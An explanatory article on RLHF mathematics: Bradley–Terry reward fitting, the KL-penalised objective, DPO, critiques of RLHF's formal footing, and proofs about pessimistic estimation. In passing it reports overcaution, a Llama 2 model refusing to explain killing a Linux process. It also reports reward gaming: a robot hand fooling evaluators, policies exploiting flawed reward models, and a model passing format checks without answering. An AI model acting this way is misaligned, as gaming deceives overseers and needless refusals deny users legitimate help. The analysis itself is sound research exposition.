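# Formulating reinforcement learning from human feedback as a mathematical problem

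## How RLHF works and the mathematics it already uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique for training machine-learning models on tasks where people can recognise a good output more easily than they can define one. People compare the model's outputs. A second model learns from those comparisons to score any output, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that score well. Researchers developed the technique on video games and simulated robots. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

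RLHF uses mostly standard mathematics: a logistic model of choice from 1952, an expected reward to maximise, and a penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point. Some researchers have argued that these parts together do not give a rigorous formulation of the whole procedure. Each part is well understood, though, and an example with only two possible responses is enough to show how they work.

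### The original loop

Reinforcement learning concerns an agent that acts in an environment. The agent observes a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written π, gives each action a probability in each state, and training consists of changing the policy. A trajectory is the record of states and actions that results from running it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a trajectory τ as

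p_π(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states and the last factor describes how the environment responds. Ordinary reinforcement learning also assumes a reward function, which attaches a number to each state and action, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total.

For many tasks, nobody can write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The paper replaces the missing function with a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict reward. Three processes run at once. In the first, the policy acts and a standard algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward. The second picks pairs of short clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person, who chooses the better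 clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The third refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the first process then uses the new version.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors needed three to five seconds to judge a pair. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder, and after 5,500 human comparisons the agent could not get past the first level of Qbert. In Enduro, a driving game, it did better than the algorithm that had access to the score. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no reward function.

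### The version for language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. A trajectory now has a single step, in which the state is a prompt x and the action is a complete response y. This simplifies the setting, because the environment's dynamics no longer matter and the policy is just a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to a prompt.

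The recipe that later work treats as canonical comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT. It has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. Labellers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. This used 33,000 prompts.
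3. Reinforcement learning. The policy answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty holds it near the model from the first stage.

That fixed starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

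The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a comparison is better thought of as a random draw from a population's judgements than as a fact about which response is better. The preference function p(a ≻ b | x) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator, shown prompt x, prefers response a to response b. This definition requires no assumptions about why people choose as they do.

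### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model needs such an assumption, and nearly all of this work takes it from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Under the Bradley–Terry model every response has a reward r(x, y), and

p(a ≻ b | x) = exp r(x, a) / [exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)] = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who wins.

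Given N comparisons, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser of each, the likelihood of the data is the product of the N probabilities:

L(r) = ∏ᵢ σ( r(xᵢ, y_w,ᵢ) − r(xᵢ, y_l,ᵢ) )

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to maximise L or, equivalently, to minimise −ln L. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula, with a clip's reward equal to the sum of the rewards at its steps. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people misjudge or mis-click at some constant rate however obvious the answer. Without this assumption, the formula predicts almost no mistakes when one clip is far better than the other.

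Now take one prompt and two responses, a and b, and suppose that 80 of 100 annotators prefer a. Write g for the reward gap r(a) − r(b). The log-likelihood is 80 ln σ(g) + 20 ln σ(−g), and its derivative, 80(1 − σ(g)) − 20σ(g), is zero when σ(g) = 0.8. That gives

g = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

The comparisons determine only the difference between rewards, so rewards of 1.386 and 0 fit exactly as well as rewards of 11.386 and 10. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that shifting the rewards by any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that the next step produces. Implementers can therefore choose the shift, and Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of their human-written demonstrations to zero. Rescaling the rewards, however, can change the final policy, because dividing every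 reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight by it. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to unit variance.

### From a reward to a policy

The last step looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

The first expectation is over prompts and responses drawn from π, and the second is over prompts only. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one prompt equals Σ_y π(y | x) ln[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The number β > 0 controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

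Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy varied and keeps its text within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, the penalty also partly defined the task, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

If π may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution:

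π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

So the best policy is the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of reward over β and rescaled to sum to one. Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula, and Rafailov and colleagues set out the short proof. Take logarithms of the definition of π\* to get r = β ln(π\*/π_ref) + β ln Z, and substitute this for r in the objective. For each prompt what remains is

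β ln Z(x) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π\*(· | x) )

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique maximizer.

If the reference policy in the two-response example gives a and b half the time each, then with β = 1 the weights are ½ · 4 and ½ · 1, and the optimal policy answers a with probability 4/5. With β = 0.5, the exponential for a is 4² = 16, and the probability of a rises to 16/17, about 94%. On the β = 1 objective, the 80/20 policy scores 0.916, while always answering a and staying at the reference policy both score 0.693. Always answering a earns more reward than the reference policy, but the penalty exactly cancels the gain.

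| Penalty weight β | Probability of a if the reference gives it 50% | Probability of a if the reference gives it 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 1 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 64% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The policy's 80% at β = 1 matches the share of people who prefer answer a only because the reference policy is uniform and β happens to be 1. If the starting model gives a only 10% of the time, the same preferences and the same β raise that to 31%, so a is still the less common answer even though 80% of people prefer it. Lower values of β push the policy towards always giving the majority's choice. The comparisons don't determine the right β, so the designer has to choose it.

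Nobody can compute the formula's target directly for a real language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. PPO approaches the target by sampling responses. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum in a test with a known reward. Their policy was well short of it after two million training episodes, but more training closed most of the gap.

Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward, which gives r as β ln(π\*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so they could fit the policy to the comparisons in one step. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning stage. In the example, at β = 0.5, the policy that DPO fits to an 80% preference is again 16/17.

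### One pass or many

The procedure described since the Bradley–Terry formula collects comparisons, fits the reward model, and optimises the policy against it in a single pass. The 2017 loop kept refitting the reward model to comparisons of the current policy's outputs. In an iterative procedure like this, the data depend on the policy.

Christiano and colleagues tried training the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, without refitting it later. The results were poor and sometimes bizarre. In Pong, the agent at times learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies. The early clips contained too little of the behaviour that the later policy would show.

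The evidence from text is more mixed. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model fitted once with one refitted 19 times during the run. Refitting made no difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. For summaries, labellers preferred the refitted version 65% of the time on news articles and 64% on Reddit posts, according to the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 71% for Reddit. However, the team could not do many repeat runs and found considerable variation between them. The continuous set-up was also hard to operate, because a bug in any part stopped everything and bad labels had often entered the reward model before anyone noticed. They recommended working in batches, with the reward model frozen during each round of policy training. Ouyang and colleagues said their second and third stages could be repeated in this way, but most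 of their comparisons came from the supervised models, so InstructGPT is closer to fitting the reward model once.

Both forms remain in use. According to Lambert's book (last revised in September 2026), leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, although their developers have not published the full recipes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also says that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and are not very open about it. A recent published example of the single pass is *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe that uses no new human labels. An existing open reward model scores new responses from the policy and stays fixed throughout training.

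Developers increasingly do without human comparisons when a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores a response by, for example, running unit tests or matching a final number. Lambert counts it as one of three main post-training methods, with supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and places most of the current innovation there. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports choosing verifiable rewards over RLHF because every training prompt had an unambiguous check, which made a noisy reward model unnecessary. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training altogether for reasoning and agent work. Preference training remains in use because programs cannot check qualities such as tone and helpfulness. Passing an automatic check also does not guarantee that an answer is useful. In the corporate project behind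 *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), developers moved from DPO to automatic checks on whether responses followed formatting instructions. Scores rose quickly but answers became shorter, and in one case the model gave the required initials without answering the user's question.

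## What it means to say that RLHF has no rigorous formulation

The complaint that RLHF lacks a rigorous formulation comes from Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, a paper on training simulated robots from preferences. After describing RLHF's iterative loop, they wrote that, however well it works in practice, "a rigorous mathematical formulation for RLHF is missing from the literature". They did not say what would count as one. In an appendix they repeated the claim more narrowly, "with special emphasis on the alignment objective and evaluations".

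### Three possible meanings

The claim that RLHF has no rigorous formulation is false if it means that RLHF has no mathematics. The Bradley–Terry likelihood and the KL-penalised objective are exact, and the latter has a closed-form solution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the entire loop in a dozen lines of pseudocode.

It might instead mean that nobody had stated the loop as a single problem to which its output is the solution. A procedure and a problem are different things. There are many ways to compute the square root of 2, and anyone can check the result, because x² = 2 is a condition on the answer that makes no reference to how anyone found it. Here is iterative RLHF as a procedure, with D_k for the comparisons available in round k:

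- r_k = the reward function that maximises the likelihood L(r) on D_k
- π_k = the policy that maximises J(π) when r_k is the reward
- D_{k+1} = D_k together with new comparisons of responses from π_k

Each line is a precise instruction, but none gives a condition on the final pair (r, π) for judging whether the loop has succeeded. One possible condition is that refitting on the policy's own data changes neither r nor π. Another is that the pair does better than any other, counting its effect on the data. These conditions can be satisfied by different pairs, and Christiano and colleagues specified neither.

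The sentence might also mean that nobody had defined a successful outcome. Christiano and colleagues stated their goal only "informally", as producing behaviour that the human prefers while asking as few questions as possible. They made this precise only for the case where the human's preferences come from a reward function. The agent should then earn a high total of that reward, which an experimenter who knows the function can measure. Otherwise, a person has to watch the agent and judge it against a goal stated in ordinary language. They acknowledged that the method would be useful in practice in exactly this second situation, where their precise criterion can't be applied.

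*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example that shows why the definition of success matters. An evaluator always rates actions of type A at 1, but rates actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when the evaluator overlooks their value. A wins 60% of head-to-head comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives A the higher reward, by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and training pushes the policy towards A. Yet B averages 4 even on the evaluator's own ratings. Whether this training run failed depends on whether the aim was to win comparisons or to produce value, and the standard equations don't specify which.

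Chakraborty and colleagues mostly mean the loop, since their next sentences are about where the comparison data come from and their remedy is to state the whole loop as one bilevel problem. The word "evaluations" in the appendix points more to the question of success, but their version of RLHF doesn't settle that question, because its main objective is still the likelihood of the comparisons. In their experiments, simulated teachers answered according to a known reward function, with some human-like mistakes and short-sightedness. The researchers then scored each policy by its total reward under that function, which their RLHF objective reflects only through the teachers' answers.

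### The argument, premise by premise

The case that Chakraborty and colleagues make against existing RLHF is short:

1. The policy produces the behaviour that people compare, so the comparison data depend on the policy.
2. The reward-fitting step treats those data as given.
3. So the two training steps do not optimise a common objective, and the reward model learns from an incorrect one.

They blame this for a gap in performance between existing methods and an agent that trains on the true reward.

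In the 2017 loop, the data depended on the policy, but this is not true of all RLHF. In the single-pass version, the final policy never influences the comparisons, so the procedure is two problems in sequence, with no circularity. The first is to find the reward function r̂ that maximises L(r) on the fixed data, and the second is to find the policy that maximises J(π) under r̂. Both problems have exact answers in the earlier example, where 80 of 100 annotators preferred response a.

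Fitting a reward does have difficulties. If all 100 annotators prefer a, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between a's reward and the alternative's grows, so no finite reward maximises it. A small penalty on large rewards fixes this, and the reward-fitting equation in Casper and colleagues can include one. They also point out that many different reward models can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data. But these are ordinary problems of statistical estimation and would arise under any formulation. The charge that RLHF has no rigorous formulation therefore applies mainly to iterative RLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues describe this version, although their sentence is about RLHF in general.

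Even in the iterative version, the data depend on the policy in a more complicated way than the premise suggests. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on resampled data and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. They also refitted the models on every comparison collected so far, including those from older policies. Chakraborty and colleagues set out to formalise this loop, but they simplify it by modelling each pair as two independent draws from the current optimal policy.

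The equation for reward fitting does treat the data as given. Its likelihood does not account for how a candidate reward would change the policy and therefore the comparisons collected. But Chakraborty and colleagues overstate the point when they say that the existing pipeline "completely ignores" this dependence. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting feedback during training and reported that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. They also chose their reinforcement-learning algorithms partly for robustness to a changing reward. So researchers knew about the dependence and responded by gathering new data, but they did not build it into the objective. Whether doing so would change the answer depends on conditions that need separate treatment.

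The inference to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because the two training steps ought to have different objectives. The reward model should fit the human data, and the policy should score well under the reward model. If a developer instead chose the reward model to maximise J, the same quantity that the policy maximises, the "best" reward model would be one that gives unlimited reward. In the two-response example with β = 1, adding 10 to both rewards raises the best achievable J from 0.916 to 10.916 without changing the policy or the fit to the data. Kaufmann and colleagues do warn that fitting a reward to comparisons and then using it to train an agent may lead to suboptimal policies. The loop still lacks a statement of how the two steps fit together, including what each should assume about the other's response.

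An agent with the true reward has an advantage over one that must infer the reward from a limited number of error-prone comparisons, even with a perfect fitting objective. The performance gap alone therefore does not show that the fitting objective is at fault. Better evidence is that the algorithm in *PARL* came closer to the performance of the agent with the true reward than the older methods did.

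### Formal models before 2023

Researchers had also been formalizing learning from preferences for over a decade. Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011. In 2012, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues published a paper on it subtitled "A formal framework and a policy iteration algorithm", which Chakraborty and colleagues cite in their appendix. Chakraborty and colleagues also cite a 2012 Bayesian model by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, in which the learner infers an unknown target policy from preferences between trajectories. By 2017, researchers had defined a preference-based Markov decision process, which keeps the usual states, actions and transitions but replaces the reward function with comparisons of trajectories.

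The duelling bandit is the strongest challenge to the claim. A learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins a noisy comparison. Its objective is to keep regret low, where regret is the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. In the 80/20 example, one common version adds 0.3 to regret (80% minus an even chance) each time the learner compares a with b, and nothing when it compares a with itself. The learner's choices determine its data, and the objective accounts for this because every informative comparison adds to regret. The model also has proven bounds.

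*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes duelling-bandit theory as closely related to RLHF. RLHF for language models is itself a kind of bandit problem, because its trajectories have only one step. However, the paper notes that the theory mostly concerns much smaller models, datasets and tasks, and would need substantial experiments before anyone could apply it. The basic duelling-bandit formulation also has no separate reward model, so it leaves out the interaction that *PARL* studies.

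Christiano and colleagues pointed to a formal framework from 2016, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot both act to maximise the human's reward function. They said their method could be seen as the special case in which the human can only state preferences. But they mentioned the framework in passing and did not derive their algorithm from it.

The sentence in *PARL* is therefore wrong about learning from preferences in general, but it is much more defensible if it refers only to the procedure that made RLHF successful, in which developers alternate between training a neural reward model and training a neural policy.

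### What a complete formulation would contain

A complete formulation of RLHF has to settle six things. The table fills them in for the standard recipes.

| Part | What it settles | Single-pass RLHF | Iterative RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What makes one policy better than another, whatever reward model anyone has fitted | Blank | Blank |
| Model of the human | How a judgement arises from a pair of responses | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry |
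| Source of the data | Which responses people compare | A fixed dataset | Outputs of current and earlier policies, but the reward-fitting objective omits this |
| Coupling | How each training step affects the other | One way, from reward model to policy | Both ways, but only as a procedure |
| Solution concept | What condition the final result satisfies | Best fit to the data, then best policy for that fit | Blank |
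| Guarantee | How close the result comes to the target | None in the recipe itself | None in the recipe itself |

The last row applies only to the recipes, not to the whole literature. Theorists have proved guarantees for idealised versions, and Chakraborty and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on preference-based reinforcement learning with "finite-time guarantees" in its title.

J(π) doesn't supply the missing target, because it contains the fitted reward and so can't be used to judge whether that reward was any good. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the fitted function as a surrogate for the true reward, and say that researchers tacitly assume that both lead to the same optimal policy. Anyone who accepts that a true reward exists can define the target by substituting it for the fitted reward in J. Otherwise, a developer could solve both problems of single-pass RLHF exactly and still be unable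 to tell from the equations whether the result was a success. The target is missing even in single-pass RLHF, whereas the solution concept is missing only when the loop repeats.

### What critics said the model left out

Casper and colleagues set out a simple framework for RLHF and said straight away that it fails to reflect reality. In it, the developer samples an example xᵢ from the model and receives feedback

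yᵢ = f(H, xᵢ, εᵢ)

where H is a single human whose desires fit some reward function and εᵢ is random noise. Reward fitting and policy training follow as usual. Casper and colleagues say in the text that developers repeat these steps, but the equations describe a single round.

Most of Casper and colleagues' objections concern H, the human, who in practice is many people who often disagree. In three major projects, agreement among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. Standard methods treat the disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. Even one person's values may not fit a reward function, because they depend on context and change over time. For these two reasons, Casper and colleagues call the usual approach "doubly-misspecified".

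Another objection is that the formulation misdescribes the data. Evaluators sometimes see only part of what happened. In one case, people judged a simulated robot hand from two-dimensional images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping the object. Evaluators can also influence the examples they judge, for instance by steering an open-ended conversation with the model.

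Casper and colleagues also list the problem at the centre of *PARL*. When the reward model overrates a feature, the policy produces more of it, and features that the reward model underrates disappear from the data. Once the policy stops producing alternatives, new feedback can hardly correct the error. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF, but they class representing a diverse society with one reward function as a fundamental limitation.

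Their own replacement for the feedback equation is

xᵢ ~ s(π, H_sample, c_sample), yᵢ = f( v(π, xᵢ), H_feedback, c_feedback )

One person, in some context c, helps to generate the example through a sampling process s. Another person, perhaps in a different context, sees a rendering v of the example and gives feedback f. Both people come from a population. This describes the human and the data far more accurately, but it is so general that nobody could fit a model without specifying s, v and f. It also adds no target or solution concept. If anything, it makes the target harder to define, because a population of people in varying contexts does not supply one reward function to maximise.

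### Why RLHF worked anyway

InstructGPT turned out well without a formally specified target, probably because its developers supplied the missing parts by hand. For example, they used the model's win rate against GPT-3 as a target, even though it appears in no training equation.

Developers run similar checks during training. Christiano and colleagues held back 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, to validate each reward model, and adjusted the regularisation to keep the error on these comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error. For language models, Casper and colleagues say that the usual remedy for an outdated reward model is to collect fresh labels after a certain amount of policy training. If developers wait too long, the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable, but if they refresh too soon, they waste information in the existing labels. Labelled validation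 data from the regions the policy is exploring also make over-optimisation easier to detect, so developers can stop training early if people's ratings start to fall while the reward model's scores keep rising.

The KL penalty limits the damage from undetected errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates response b by one unit, the odds of b under the optimal policy are multiplied by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1 but about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense. They also cite work that gives the penalty a formal meaning. The formula for the optimal policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of reward over β as the evidence. But they call a model trained on web text a convenient starting point rather than a principled one. The penalty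 is useful even when nobody can say what the ideal policy would be, because it keeps the policy near one that already works reasonably well.

Developers continue to correct models after release. Lambert and Calandra cite a 2023 talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, on how the company repeatedly retrained ChatGPT on user data to reduce problems such as evasiveness and verbosity.

These substitutes have weaknesses. Developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results. Casper and colleagues warn that failures in training and evaluation will be correlated, because human approval was also the training signal. Good results for each component don't guarantee a good model either. Lambert and Calandra describe the reward model, the policy and the evaluation metrics as "numerically decoupled". Their example is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to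 explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently because of the word "kill". They say one could argue that such mismatches come from the lack of a formal objective for human preferences, but they also consider the existing objective effective enough to be worth heavy investment.

Both judgements seem reasonable. Developers can find a workable β, labelling schedule and stopping point by trial and error as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. People already can't do this reliably on some tasks. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

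## What the statistical theory of preference learning proves

Nearly all the guarantees that theorists have proved for idealised versions of RLHF assume that a true reward function r\* exists and that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model with that reward. This assumption supplies a measure of success that doesn't depend on any fitted reward model. Write V(π) for the average true reward of the responses that a policy π gives, and π_best for the policy with the highest V. The loss of a trained policy π̂ is then

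V(π_best) − V(π̂)

The theorems bound this loss in terms of n, the number of comparisons. If the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, for example, halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

### What comparisons can determine

Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, no amount of data can determine the reward of a single response. This does no harm in a one-step task, because a policy never has to choose between responses to different prompts. But a theorem can then bound only errors in reward differences, and the algorithms have to measure rewards relative to a reference response or policy.

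The comparisons also have to connect the responses. If people compare a with b, and c with d, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other, even unlimited data can't determine whether a is better than c, and the rewards for that single prompt have two unknown constants. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, point out that when every response has its own reward, only one constant per prompt remains unknown as long as some chain of comparisons links each response to every other.

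Learning the size of a reward difference is harder than learning its sign, and the information about size comes from annotators' inconsistency. If annotators always picked the better response, their comparisons would yield only a ranking. Three outcomes with rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 have the same ranking as three with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. But if an agent must choose between the middle outcome and an even gamble on the other two, which has an expected reward of 0.5, it should gamble in the first case and take the middle outcome in the second. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify when people are perfectly consistent. They prove the same when the link function, the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities, is unknown, even if there are only two candidates for it. The Bradley–Terry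 model avoids both problems by assuming the logistic curve. For language models, the KL penalty also makes the size of reward differences important.

### The error in the fitted reward

Zhu and colleagues study single-pass RLHF with a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The vector φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and response, and only the weights θ are learned. In a language model, the features could come from the network with its last layer removed.

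For comparison i, let zᵢ be the features of one response minus the features of the other. Define the matrix Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ. If θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood fit and θ\* the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_Σ ≤ C · √[ (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ]

where C is a universal constant and a small regularisation term is left out. The quantity on the left is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences, taken over the pairs that people actually compared. So the fit converges at the rate 1/√n, but only in the sense that it becomes accurate on pairs like those in the data.

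The number γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)) is the slope of the logistic curve at R, the largest reward difference the model allows. When one response is far better than the other, the curve is nearly flat, so a large change in reward barely changes how often people choose it. The number of comparisons the bound requires grows with 1/γ², which is about 26 for R = 1 and about 22,600 for R = 5. These are worst-case figures, not practical estimates of how many labels to buy, and a real dataset in which most pairs are close would probably need far fewer comparisons.

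The linear assumption matters more. Zhu and colleagues also analyse nonlinear rewards, but their bound then contains a term for the reward function's curvature, and this term does not vanish as n grows. They leave open how to remove it. The convergence result therefore covers reward models in which developers train only the last layer, not the whole network.

InstructGPT's developers split each labeller's ranking into pairs and fitted the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Zhu and colleagues show that this method still converges if rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks a response as best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. Fitting the whole ranking directly is more efficient with plenty of data, and it gave smaller errors in their simulations, especially for rankings of nine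 responses.

### How a small reward error produces a bad policy

An accurate fit on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good policy, because the policy may choose a response that people rarely compared. For example, suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c. People compare a with b 100 times, and a wins 80. They compare c with b only six times, and c wins five. If c is actually only as good as b, it would still win at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time.

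With b's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are ln 4 for a and ln 5 for c. The standard error of such an estimate is roughly 1/√[m·p(1 − p)], where m is the number of comparisons and p is the share won.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Standard error | Fitted reward minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| b | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1.61 | 1.10 | −0.58 |

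A policy that maximises the fitted reward always answers c, whose true reward is 1.39 lower than that of a. A policy that maximises the last column answers a. This second approach is called pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value compatible with the data.

More data may not fix the problem if the new comparisons are between the wrong responses. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four responses and two features, A and B. Response 1 has both features, response 2 has only A, response 3 has neither, and response 4 has only B. Feature A adds −1 to the reward and feature B adds 0.1, so response 4 is the best. All but one of the n comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, which settles the value of B. The remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, is the only evidence about A. About 27% of the time the annotator prefers response 2, and the fitted value of A is then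 positive. The resulting policy chooses response 1 or 2, and its reward is at least 1 below that of response 4. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, although the proof as written assumes more than 500 comparisons.

The pessimistic policy's loss on the same data shrinks like 1/√n. This holds even though nobody compared response 4 with anything, because the difference between responses 1 and 2 is exactly feature B. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, and the results matched the theory.

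The example is artificial because the crucial pair gets one comparison no matter how large the dataset is. If that pair made up a fixed share of the data, the ordinary fit would eventually get A right. But language models have so many possible responses that any realistic dataset will leave most of them out.

### Why the bound contains a coverage term

The proof that pessimism works is short. Let V̂(π) be the pessimistic value of π, which is the lowest value that any θ in the confidence set gives it, where the confidence set contains every θ close enough to the fit to satisfy the error bound. Measure all values relative to the same reference response. The chosen policy π̂ maximises V̂, and its loss is the sum of three differences:

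- V̂(π̂) − V(π̂), the amount by which the pessimistic value overstates the chosen policy. This is at most zero if the confidence set contains θ\*, since the lowest value in the set can't exceed the true one.
- V̂(π_best) − V̂(π̂), which is also at most zero, because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value of any policy.
- V(π_best) − V̂(π_best), the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy. Only this difference can be positive.

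So the loss is at most (θ\* − θ) · φ̄ for some θ in the confidence set, where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses minus that of the reference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates this into two factors:

loss ≤ ‖θ\* − θ‖_Σ · √( φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄ )

The error bound for the fit controls the factor ‖θ\* − θ‖_Σ, which shrinks like 1/√n. The coverage term, √(φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄), is large when the best policy's responses differ from the reference's in a way that responses within the compared pairs rarely differed.

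In the case with three responses, the coverage term relative to b is √(106/100) ≈ 1.03 for a and √(106/6) ≈ 4.20 for c. Since a is the best response, the bound for the pessimistic policy contains only the term for a, 1.03, and does not depend on how poorly the data cover c.

Without pessimism, the argument fails to bound V̂(π̂) − V(π̂). If V̂ is the ordinary fitted value, this difference is the overestimate for a policy that was chosen because its estimate was high. To bound it, the data must cover every policy that might be chosen. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same criticism of popular methods that train on fixed data. They say that these methods need uniform coverage of all prompts and responses to find the best policy, which is extremely hard because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

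Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Given enough data, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a constant times Λ√(d/n) on every problem whose coverage term is at most Λ. Pessimism's worst-case loss is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible.

The choice of reference affects the result. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so comparing them gives no information about it, and the coverage term for (1, 1) is unbounded if the reference is zero. If the reference is (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the term is at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

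Developers don't normally compute confidence sets for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a practical form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. This is plausible when the compared responses came from the reference policy, but the penalty depends on how likely a response is under that policy, not on how many people judged it. In the three-response case, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the fitted rewards produce a policy that answers c 50% of the time. With the true rewards it would answer c 17% of the time, and with the pessimistic rewards 14%.

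### Longer tasks and general reward functions

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to whole trajectories and to general classes of reward function, including neural networks. Its algorithm keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best fit, then chooses the policy with the greatest worst-case advantage over a reference policy.

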